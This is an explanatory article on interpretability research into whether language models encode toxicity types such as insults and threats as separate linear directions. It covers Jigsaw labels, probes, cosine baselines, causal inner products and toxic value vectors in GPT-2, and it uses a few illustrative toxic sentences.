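# Does toxicity in language models split into separate linear directions for insult, threat and other types?

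## Toxic language, its types, and directions in activation space

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or hateful language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. For example, "You are too stupid to edit this page" is only an insult, while "I know where you park, and I will be waiting tonight" is only a threat. Most readers would call both sentences toxic, although they share almost no words and do harm in different ways. A language model that can recognise or produce such sentences presumably represents their toxicity internally. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, disagree about whether models use one representation for both sentences or a separate one for each.

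### How researchers label toxic language

The usual definition of toxic language comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for moderating online conversation. Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this public definition requires both the rudeness and the effect, whereas Jigsaw's instructions to its raters accepted either one. They also doubt the effect, since toxic posts hold some readers' attention and repel others. The definition covers only language, so a polite question about how to forge a prescription is a harmful request (a prompt asking for dangerous or illegal help) but contains no toxic language.

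Much of the work on types of toxicity uses data from Jigsaw's public competition, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the comments come from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters gave each comment six yes/no labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The training set has 159,571 English comments, with far fewer threats than insults. Hugging Face's description of the data, *JigsawToxicityPred*, has no information on how many raters judged each comment or who they were. In a related set of more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments, several paid workers on the Crowdflower platform judged each one, according to figshare's *Wikipedia Talk Labels*.

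One comment can carry several of the six labels. For example, "Shut your damn mouth, you moron, or I will shut it for you" is plausibly obscene, insulting and threatening. The general label "toxic" is a separate yes/no field, so a rater can mark a comment as identity hate without also marking it as toxic. In practice, the insulting comments and the obscene comments largely overlap, which affects any method that compares the two groups.

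Jigsaw's other scheme is used by the Perspective API, a free online service that has scored short texts since 2017. The service uses machine learning models trained on comments that people had labelled. The scheme's categories are similar but not identical to those of the competition.

| Kind of language | Jigsaw competition label | Perspective attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic in general | toxic | toxicity |
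| Strongly toxic | severe toxic | severe toxicity |
| Insults | insult | insult |
| Threats | threat | threat |
| Attacks on a group identity | identity hate | identity attack |
| Obscenity and swearing | obscene | profanity |
| Sexual content | no label | sexually explicit |
| Form of the label | yes or no, from human raters | score from 0 to 1, from a model |

A Perspective score estimates how likely a text is to have an attribute, not how severe the text is, so a threat score of 0.9 does not mean a worse threat than a score of 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a half-toxic collection of texts, which no real forum resembles. More important here, Jigsaw defined each attribute in one sentence and never explained how the attributes relate to overall toxicity or whether the list is complete.

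The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to obtain new scores or check old ones.

Perspective also supplied the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, the standard test of how toxic a model's writing becomes. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, split each sentence in half, and scored the halves separately. The first half serves as the prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts score 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic. Experimenters have a model continue each prompt, often 25 times, and score the continuations with Perspective. The expected maximum toxicity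 is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Some experimenters use only a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that tend to draw highly toxic continuations.

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against their own judgments, and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by the language model GPT-2. The scores also change between versions of the API. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts with a later version, and about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 changed the other way. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) found that the scores for general toxicity, profanity and insult correlate strongly across a sample of 22,000 prompts, while threat, identity attack and sexually explicit correlate only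 weakly with the others, so the labels already have some structure before anyone looks inside a model.

Human judgements leave open whether toxicity divides into separate types. Category schemes assume that it does, but people apply the categories inconsistently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed on whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used a single scale instead of separate types. They studied hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity because it targets people as members of a group. They had 11,143 online workers answer ten survey items about 50,070 social media comments. Hugging Face's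 *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists insult, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence and genocide among the items. They then used a statistical model to place each comment on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. In this model, a rater's answer depends on the comment's position, how extreme a comment must be to get that answer on that item, and how severe the rater is. Insults rank below violence on the proposed scale, so a violent comment should usually be insulting too. All ten items correlate positively with one another, between 0.31 and 0.93, which is compatible with a single scale but doesn't prove that one is enough. A single scale poorly describes comments like the threat about the parked car, which insults nobody.

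### Activations as points on a sheet of paper

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which it revises in a series of layers. Each layer computes a correction from this list and adds it to the list. The running list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the result with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability that token *y* follows text *x* as proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)), where λ(*x*) is the final activation and γ(*y*) is the output vector of *y*. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point the same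 way.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they contained only two. Every activation at a given layer would then be a point on a plane. An experimenter runs many comments through the model and averages the activations within each comment, so that each comment becomes one point. Suppose the neutral comments cluster around (1, 1), the insults around (4, 2) and the threats around (2, 4). These numbers are invented, but researchers perform the same operations on real activations.

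A direction is an arrow on this sheet. The simplest way to obtain one is to subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, which is called the difference in means. Subtracting the average for neutral comments from the average for insults gives (3, 1), which points mostly to the right. Doing the same for threats gives (1, 3), which points mostly upwards. If the experimenter pools equal numbers of insults and threats into a single toxic set, the result is (2, 2), the diagonal between the two.

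Cosine similarity measures the angle between arrows regardless of their length:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine equals 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The insult and threat arrows have a dot product of 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Each arrow has a cosine of about 0.89 with the diagonal. Both figures describe the same three clusters, but an experimenter might conclude that one toxicity direction covers both types well after seeing only the 0.89, or that there are two directions after seeing only the 0.6.

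A linear probe finds a direction by training. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and uses the total to predict a label or a score. With weights (1, 1), the total is 2 at the centre of the neutral comments and 6 at both toxic centres, so a threshold of 4 separates toxic from neutral. Researchers then read the weights as an arrow, which here is again the diagonal. The arrow depends on the task. A probe trained to pick out insults from a mixture of threats and neutral comments could use the weights (1, −1), which give 2 for insults, 0 for neutral comments and −2 for threats. These weights detect insults well, but they point in a quite different direction from the insult arrow (3, 1).

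The subspace of a set of directions contains every point reachable by combining them. A single arrow gives a line. The insult and threat arrows together cover the whole sheet because the sheet has only two dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the same two arrows would span a single plane, which is a small part of that space.

Vocabulary projection interprets a direction by listing the tokens whose output vectors are most similar to it. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) use cosine similarity to find these tokens in *DAPI*, a method for reducing toxic output. If one direction's list consisted of insults and another's of words for violence, that would be some evidence that the two directions represent different concepts. It would not be conclusive, because Waldis and colleagues caution that the tokens nearest to a vector may not express all the information in the activations.

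All of these methods describe where activations lie, but they don't show whether the model uses a direction when it writes. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) objects that directions found from averages or probes may predict toxicity without causing it. To test for a cause, researchers intervene. One intervention, ablation, removes a direction or a subspace from the activations or the model's weights to see what behaviour changes. Ablating the diagonal from the points on the sheet moves the neutral centre to (0, 0), the insults to (1, −1) and the threats to (−1, 1). Toxic and neutral comments no longer differ along the diagonal, but insults and threats remain as far apart as before.

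Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs, in order to change its output. For example, subtracting the general toxicity arrow (2, 2) from an insult at (4, 2) moves it to (2, 0), somewhat to the side of the neutral comments. Subtracting the insult arrow (3, 1) instead moves it to (1, 1), in the middle of the neutral comments. The picture doesn't show whether that difference would matter for what a real model writes.

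### One direction or several

This picture is useful only if real models represent concepts as directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) attributes this wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and co-authors, and counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, compared with 5 by the end of 2022. A "feature" can be any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate, such as the gender of a noun, the sentiment of a film review or the toxicity of a comment. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes an activation, under this hypothesis, as roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by its own amount. For example, the activation for a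 rude comment about football would include a direction for rudeness and a direction for football.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that all features are represented linearly, and a weak form, that some are. Lee and colleagues describe three senses of "represent" that Park and co-authors distinguished. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept may all differ along a shared subspace, a linear probe may be able to measure the concept, or adding a vector may be enough to change it. A concept that is linear in one sense is not necessarily linear in the others, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) refers to a family of hypotheses. Steering requires the third sense. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and alter activations, treats the hypothesis as the theoretical foundation of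 the whole approach.

Lee and colleagues further argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a specific model, place in that model, definition of the feature and dataset. For example, a "toxicity direction" from Wikipedia comments with yes/no labels and one from web sentences with Perspective scores are directions for two somewhat different features, even if both come from the same layer of the same model.

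On the single-direction view, toxicity is one such feature, so the further an activation lies along one direction, the more toxic the text. This view is convenient because it requires only toxic/non-toxic labels and yields a single vector to subtract. It is also consistent with the single scale of Kennedy and colleagues, on which violence ranks above insult. Cho and colleagues object that a probe trained on unbalanced data may mostly capture the common types of toxicity, so that subtracting its vector leaves rarer types in place.

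The rival hypothesis is that a model represents each type of toxic language along its own direction. A stricter version adds that these directions are at right angles to one another. In the sheet-of-paper example, the cosine between the insult and threat arrows would then be 0 instead of 0.6.

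## What the hypothesis predicts and how measurements can mislead

When researchers say that toxicity splits into directions, they make at least five separate claims, including that the directions are at right angles. A result that supports one claim can leave the rest open. To state these claims, let *h*(*x*) be the model's average activation on comment *x* at some layer, and let *v*ₖ be the difference in mean *h* between comments of type *k* and harmless comments.

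### Five claims

1. Detection: a linear probe can tell each type from harmless text. Formally, every type *k* has weights *w*ₖ and a threshold *b*ₖ such that *w*ₖ · *h*(*x*) lies above *b*ₖ for comments of type *k* and below it for harmless ones, with few errors on comments that played no part in training. The claim would fail for threats if the best linear probe classified 55% of new comments correctly while a more flexible classifier reached 95% from the same activations.

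2. Discrimination: a linear probe can tell the types from one another. For every pair *j* and *k*, some weights *w* and threshold *b* put *w* · *h*(*x*) above *b* for type *j* and below it for type *k*. The claim would fail if no linear probe beat a coin toss at sorting insults from threats, even though each was easy to tell from harmless text.

3. Dimension: the directions span more than one dimension, so a matrix with *v*₁ to *v*ₖ as its rows has a rank of at least 2. The claim would fail if the threat direction were 1.5 times the insult direction, and every other direction were also a multiple of it, up to sampling error.

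4. Right angles: *v*ⱼ · *v*ₖ = 0 for every pair of types. A weaker version splits each direction into a component that all types share and a component specific to the type, and requires right angles only between the specific components. A cosine of 0.6 between insults and threats would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The weak one would fail if the specific components for insults and identity attacks pointed almost the same way.

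5. Selective control: adding a multiple of *v*ₖ to the activations makes the model more likely to write text of type *k* and leaves the probability of every other type unchanged. The claim would fail if subtracting the threat direction reduced insults as much as threats.

Detection is the weakest of these. If weights *w* and threshold *b* separate all toxic comments from harmless ones, then the same *w* and *b* detect insults, threats and every other type. On the sheet of paper, the weights (1, 1) did this for both clusters. Accurate probes for five types are therefore no evidence of five directions. A better test is to run the insult probe on threats. If it detects them as reliably as the threat probe does, one general direction is enough for detection.

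Comparing the probes' weights doesn't solve the problem, because many different weights can separate the same clusters. On the sheet, the weights (1, 0) give 1 for neutral comments, 4 for insults and 2 for threats. The weights (0, 1) give 1 for neutral comments, 2 for insults and 4 for threats. With a threshold of 1.5, either probe detects both insults and threats. The two sets of weights are at right angles even though neither is specific to one type.

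A probe's ability to tell insults from threats doesn't imply more than one dimension either. Suppose harmless comments lie at 0 on a line, insults at 2 and threats at 4. A threshold of 3 separates insults from threats, although there is only one direction. A model might represent a single scale of severity, like that of Kennedy and colleagues, this way. Conversely, the averages for insults and threats may point in clearly different directions while the individual comments scatter so widely that no probe can sort them.

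Angles between directions cannot establish selective control, which depends on what the model writes. Experiments on refusal, for example, have found directions that differ geometrically but have similar effects.

### How a shared component changes the numbers

Insults and threats presumably have something in common, since both are toxic. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a shared component *g* and a specific component *s*ₖ, so that *v*ₖ = *g* + *s*ₖ. Suppose also that all the specific components have the same length *s*, and that they are at right angles to *g* and to one another. When we multiply out the dot product of two directions, every term except the first is zero:

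*v*ⱼ · *v*ₖ = *g* · *g* + *g* · *s*ₖ + *s*ⱼ · *g* + *s*ⱼ · *s*ₖ = |*g*|²

Each direction has a squared length of |*g*|² + *s*², so the cosine between any two is

*c* = |*g*|² / (|*g*|² + *s*²)

The cosine between two types' directions is 0.5 if the shared component is as long as the specific ones and 0.8 if it is twice as long. For example, if insults have the direction (2, 1, 0, 0), threats (2, 0, 1, 0) and obscenity (2, 0, 0, 1), any two of these have a dot product of 4 and squared lengths of 5. Their cosine is therefore 0.8, even though each type has a dimension that the other two don't use.

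A natural remedy is to subtract the average of the directions, so as to remove what they share. In the example the average is (2, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Subtracting it leaves (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓) for insults and (0, −⅓, ⅔, −⅓) for threats. Their dot product is −⅓ and their squared lengths are ⅔, so the cosine is now −0.5. With *K* types, the dot product becomes −*s*²/*K* and the squared length *s*²(1 − 1/*K*), so the cosine becomes

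−1 / (*K* − 1)

For five types, the cosine after the subtraction is −0.25, so someone who expected 0 would wrongly infer that insults and threats are partly opposites.

Directions with these cosines point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three types and a regular tetrahedron for four. The same shape occurs outside toxicity. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) traces it to work on classification networks, where the final-layer representations of categories converge to the corners of a simplex, an effect known as neural collapse. Later theory found a similar structure in language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification. A simplex of toxicity types might therefore come from a general pressure to keep categories apart.

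Arithmetic alone can also produce the negative cosines. Subtracting the average leaves vectors that add up to zero. If these vectors have equal lengths, their pairwise cosines must average −1/(*K* − 1) for *K* types, whatever the original directions were. With two types the cosine is always −1, and with three equally long vectors every cosine is −0.5. With five equally long vectors the average is always −0.25, so only the differences between pairs carry information. For example, if insults and obscenity had a cosine of 0.4 after the subtraction, their specific components would overlap.

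Researchers also measure how many dimensions a set of directions needs. The singular value decomposition finds the line that captures as much as possible of the directions' total squared length, then the best line at right angles to it, and so on. In the shared-component model, the top line captures |*g*|² + *s*²/*K* of each direction's squared length, which is a share of

*c* + (1 − *c*) / *K*

In the example with three types, the first line's share is 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.87. The other *K* − 1 lines divide the rest equally. The effective rank is the number of lines needed to reach a chosen share, such as 95%. The table applies these formulas to five types.

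| Length of shared component ÷ length of specific ones | Cosine between types | Share of top component | Effective rank at 95% | Cosine after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 84% | 4 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 95% | 1 | −0.25 |

The five types have orthogonal specific components in every row. But data matching the last row would have an effective rank of 1, or 4 after subtracting the average. A low effective rank shows that the shared component is long, but the specific components may still exist and the model may still use them.

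The shared component may not be toxicity either. Every *v*ₖ subtracts the same harmless average, so anything that distinguishes the harmless comments from all the toxic ones ends up in *g*. If the harmless comments are longer and more formal than the toxic ones, *g* contains brevity and informality. Sampling noise alone can also produce a shared component. Suppose an experimenter draws four equal-sized random sets of harmless comments, labels three of them "insults", "threats" and "obscenity", and uses the fourth as the baseline. Each direction is the sampling error of its own set minus the sampling error of the baseline. These errors are independent and about equally long, so the expected cosine between any two directions is about 0.5. Using a separate harmless sample for each type removes this effect.

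Comments with several labels also raise cosines. Suppose that pure insults and pure obscenity have directions *a* and *b*, which are equally long and at right angles, and that comments with both labels have the direction *a* + *b*. If half the insults are also obscene and half the obscene comments are also insults, the average directions for the two labels are *a* + ½*b* and *b* + ½*a*, whose cosine is 0.8. The overlap between insults and obscenity in the Jigsaw data could therefore make two orthogonal directions look similar.

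### What chance produces

A cosine near zero can mislead in the opposite way, because random directions in a large space are almost always nearly at right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the typical size of the cosine between them in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. For two random vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which is a sum of *d* products, one for each dimension. Each product averages 0 and has a variance of 1/*d*², so the sum has a variance of 1/*d* and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. This is 0.028 for GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 dimensions, and 0.016 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has 4,096.

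In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 between the insult and threat directions is typical of two random directions. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from chance, although many people would call it "almost orthogonal". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly represented features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, using random constructions in which the feature vectors are approximately orthogonal. A model with a few thousand dimensions can therefore easily hold separate insult and threat directions, and it would be unremarkable to find them nearly orthogonal.

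The figure of 1/√*d* assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true in real models. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examined features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many interpretable parts. The features were spread more widely in some directions than in others, most unevenly in the middle layers. If a model's activations varied in only about 100 of its 4,096 dimensions, cosines arising by chance would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 instead of 0.016. Repeating the whole procedure on randomly chosen groups of comments gives a more realistic baseline for the cosines.

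High dimension also makes probes look better than they are. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover published a count of the ways to split a set of points into two classes with a flat boundary. On a plane, a straight line can produce all eight possible labellings of three points that are not in a line, and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points with no three in a line. In *d* dimensions, if the points meet the equivalent condition, a flat boundary can produce every labelling of up to *d* + 1 points and half of all labellings of 2(*d* + 1) points. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, these numbers are 4,097 and 8,194. A probe on such a model could perfectly separate 500 "threats" from 500 "harmless comments" even if the labels had been assigned at random.

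Perfect accuracy on the training comments is therefore uninformative when there are fewer comments than dimensions. Testing on new comments exposes a probe trained on coin-toss labels, because its accuracy falls to about 50%. But it doesn't expose a probe that has memorised something that recurs in the new comments. To detect this kind of memorisation, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels and do well on new sentences because the same words recur. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

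As a control for toxicity, researchers could randomly assign every common swearword to group A or group B and label each comment by the group of its swearword. Suppose a probe distinguishes insults from threats with 90% accuracy and group A from group B with 88% accuracy. Its success on insults and threats may then come mostly from recognising individual words. If its accuracy on the random groups were only 55%, memorised vocabulary would be a much less plausible explanation.

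### Angles depend on the inner product

Even a cosine that clearly exceeds its baseline depends on a choice of geometry. The cosine uses the ordinary dot product, which weights every coordinate equally, and this may not be the right way to compare two directions inside a model.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) explains why cosines between activations can mislead. At the last layer, the model's probabilities depend only on dot products between an activation and the output vectors. If we transform all activations with an invertible matrix and the output vectors with its inverse transpose, these dot products and the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines between activations can change completely. The training objective depends on the activations and output vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't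 favor either version.

In the sheet-of-paper example, the angle between insults and threats can change without changing the text the model writes. The insult arrow (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) along the diagonal and (1, −1) across it, and the threat arrow (1, 3) is the sum of (2, 2) and (−1, 1). Halving everything along the diagonal turns the insult arrow into (2, 0) and the threat arrow into (0, 2), so they are now at right angles and their cosine falls from 0.6 to 0. If the diagonal part of every output vector is doubled to compensate, the model still writes exactly the same text. For example, the output vector (1, 0) becomes (1.5, 0.5), and its dot product with the insult arrow is 3 both before and after.

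Detection, discrimination and dimension are all preserved under an invertible linear map of the activations. If weights *w* separate two groups of activations, suitably transformed weights separate the transformed groups, and two vectors that do not lie on one line still do not after the map. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* classifies common measurements by which maps preserve them. Every invertible linear map preserves exact rank and span, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, orthogonality and effective rank. Probe weights also transform differently from a difference in means, so the cosine between the two has no fixed meaning without a specified inner product.

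*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts that cosines are facts about the particular model that training produced, but adds that they must stay stable across training runs before anyone attributes them to more than that one run. How much the internal numbers can change without affecting the output also depends on where in the model a researcher looks. The attention mechanism compares queries and keys to determine which earlier tokens matter. The queries can be transformed without any effect on the output if the keys are transformed to compensate, so a cosine between two queries is not a property of what the model computes. The same transformation leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it is no objection to cosines measured there.

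Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product by a rule about meaning. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary freely of each other, like the language of a word (English or French) and the sex of the person it refers to. A causal inner product is one under which all such pairs are orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen word says little about the other's. This leads to

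⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *b*

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The effect is the same as whitening the space first, which means rescaling it until the output vectors vary equally in all directions, and then using the ordinary dot product. The rule does not single out one inner product. Park and colleagues found *d* remaining degrees of freedom and took the simplest option.

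They tested the causal inner product on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related ones, such as ten concerning verbs, formed visible groups. The ordinary dot product also did fairly well on LLaMA-2, but it had errors. For example, it gave the direction from common to rare words high cosines with many unrelated concepts. On the smaller model Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not capture the relations between concepts, but the causal inner product still did. Ordinary cosines may therefore be informative in one model and misleading in another.

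For toxicity, the rule risks circular reasoning. A comment can be an insult, a threat, both or neither, so one could argue that the two vary freely. A causal inner product would then make them orthogonal by definition, so measuring a right angle between them would reveal nothing new. Park and colleagues also studied only the last layer and concepts that single words can express, so their method does not transfer directly to averages over whole comments in a middle layer.

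### Toxicity as a parent concept

Insults and threats are kinds of toxic language, much as mammals and birds are kinds of animals. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to such hierarchies. It starts from the requirement that steering with the "animal" vector should make words for animals more likely without changing the relative odds of words for mammals and words for birds. If it changed those odds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

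From this requirement they prove that, under the causal inner product, the parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent. With *ℓ* for the vector of a concept, the corresponding statements for toxicity are

*ℓ*(toxic) ⊥ *ℓ*(insult) − *ℓ*(toxic)

*ℓ*(toxic) ⊥ *ℓ*(insult) − *ℓ*(threat)

The vector for insults is thus the vector for toxicity plus a remainder orthogonal to it. This is the shared-component model from above, with the parent as *g*, except that the theorem doesn't require the remainders to be mutually orthogonal. The vectors for two siblings, such as insults and threats, should then have a clearly positive cosine, since both contain the parent vector. The theory predicts more than one dimension but contradicts the strict claim that *v*ⱼ · *v*ₖ = 0, at least if insults and threats behave like mammals and birds. The comparison is imperfect because some comments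 are both insults and threats, whereas mammals and birds don't overlap.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they estimated a vector from the output vectors of its words. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own was close to 0 across the hierarchy, but only with whitening.

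They also added the vector from plants to animals. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. At the last layer, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, whatever the text. The intervention therefore measures the same geometry again and is not separate evidence of selective control. Testing selective control for toxicity requires changing the activations and then scoring the text the model writes.

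### Are these right angles trivial?

Golechha and colleagues object that the orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. They ran the original code on two new sets of categories, one of emotions and the other of random objects grouped under unrelated headings. The plots looked much like those for animals, and so did plots for animals that used random numbers in place of the model's trained output vectors.

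Golechha and colleagues begin their explanation with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the output vectors exactly orthogonal, and the theorem's relations hold for any invented hierarchy. Their example has six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors have length 1 after whitening. Tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and *a* alone is a "lant". Suppose each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses the sum, for which this relation fails.) The blegg vector then has a dot product of ⅓ with both the lant vector and itself, so it is orthogonal to the difference between the two, even though the categories mean nothing. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so whitening cannot make all its output vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations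 should still hold approximately, with errors on the order of 1/√2048, or 0.022.

Kiho Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. The cosine between sadness and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. The critics had expected opposites such as joy and sadness to have a negative cosine, but a modest positive one makes sense if both vectors contain a component for emotion, just as the vectors for insults and threats may both contain one for toxicity.

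Park also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper has two. One replaces each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine is then far from 0, as expected for unrelated vectors. If *p* and *q* are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between *p* and *q* − *p* is −0.71, because the difference contains −*p*. High dimension alone therefore cannot explain a cosine of 0 between a parent and the child-minus-parent difference.

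The other baseline shuffles the output vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning, but the right angles remained at first. Park and colleagues traced this to the word lists. Every word for a mammal is also on the list for animals, so the parent's average contains the child's words, as with the bleggs. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so that the parent's list no longer contained the whole of the child's. The right angles disappeared in the shuffled data, with cosines of around −0.2, but remained in the real data.

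The reply is convincing for WordNet, and the shuffled baseline shows how a similar comparison could mislead research on toxicity. Suppose an experimenter pools equal numbers of insults and threats to obtain a toxicity direction, then compares it with the insult direction. On the sheet of paper, the pooled arrow is (2, 2), and subtracting it from the insult arrow gives (1, −1). These two arrows are exactly orthogonal, but only because the pooled arrow is the average of two equally long arrows. The comparison is informative only if the toxicity direction comes from different comments and shuffled labels no longer produce the right angle.

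Even a right angle that passes these checks may arise from word co-occurrence alone. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assume only that words closer together in the WordNet hierarchy occur near each other more often. They fitted an exponential curve to this relation and built word vectors from the curve, without training a language model. The difference between child and parent vectors was again nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to the parent vector, and using random parents again broke the pattern. They conclude that such geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Insulting words presumably also occur near other insulting words more often than near threats. A model could therefore acquire a toxicity component, and remainders for insults and threats orthogonal to it, from these statistics alone,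 whether or not those remainders affect which kind of abuse it writes.

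## Toxic vectors and toxic subspaces in feed-forward weights

Researchers have also looked for toxicity in a model's weights, which don't change with the input text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, for weights that make toxic words more likely. Later work on toxic subspaces builds on their method and data.

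### How a feed-forward layer makes toxic words more likely

Each layer of GPT-2 has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. The feed-forward part adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(*x*) = *m*₁*u*₁ + *m*₂*u*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*u*ₙ, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

Here *x* is the activation that enters the feed-forward part. Researchers call *u*ᵢ a value vector and *k*ᵢ its key vector. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero. Training fixes the keys and values, so only the weights *m*ᵢ depend on the text. If *x* points in a similar direction to a key, the layer adds a large multiple of the matching value vector. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each, or about 98,000 in all, and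 each vector has 1,024 numbers.

A value vector *u* makes some words more likely than others. Suppose the layer adds *m* times *u*, and nothing later in the model alters the result. This multiplies the probability of token *y*, relative to a token whose output vector is at right angles to *u*, by exp(*m* γ(*y*) · *u*). If *m* is 1.5 and γ(*y*) · *u* is 2, the factor is e³, or about 20. Vocabulary projection, which here means taking these dot products, therefore shows which words the vector promotes in any text.

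To find toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained one linear probe on the last layer's activations, averaged over each comment. They used 561,808 Jigsaw comments labeled only as toxic or non-toxic, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. They then kept the model's 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's weights.

They also stacked these 128 vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to get orthogonal basis vectors. The table describes the top tokens for the first three basis vectors and some of the value vectors.

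| Vector | Words it promotes |
|---|---|
| Value vector 770, layer 19 | Swearwords, "garbage", "trash" |
| Value vector 771, layer 12 | "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" |
| Value vector 2669, layer 18 | "whining", "idiots", "stupid", "smug" |
| Value vector 255, layer 16 | "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" |
| Value vector 1438, layer 19 | Sexual terms |
| Basis vector 1 | Swearwords, "losers" |
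| Basis vector 2 | "sexually", "intercourse", "nude" |
| Basis vector 3 | Words for women's bodies, "girlfriends" |

The contrast between swearing (vector 770) and contempt (vector 771) resembles the one between Jigsaw's labels for obscenity and insult. Lee and colleagues suggest that each vector represents either a specific dimension of toxicity or a context in which toxic language occurs in the training data. For example, a vector that promotes sexual terms might be part of how the model represents abuse, or it might just help the model continue erotic fiction.

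The lists don't establish separate sub-concepts. None of them consists of threats, possibly because of the search method. The probe's top tokens are obscenities, so value vectors that resemble the probe tend to promote obscenities too. A vector that helps the model write a threat such as "I will be waiting tonight" may not resemble the probe, so the search could miss it.

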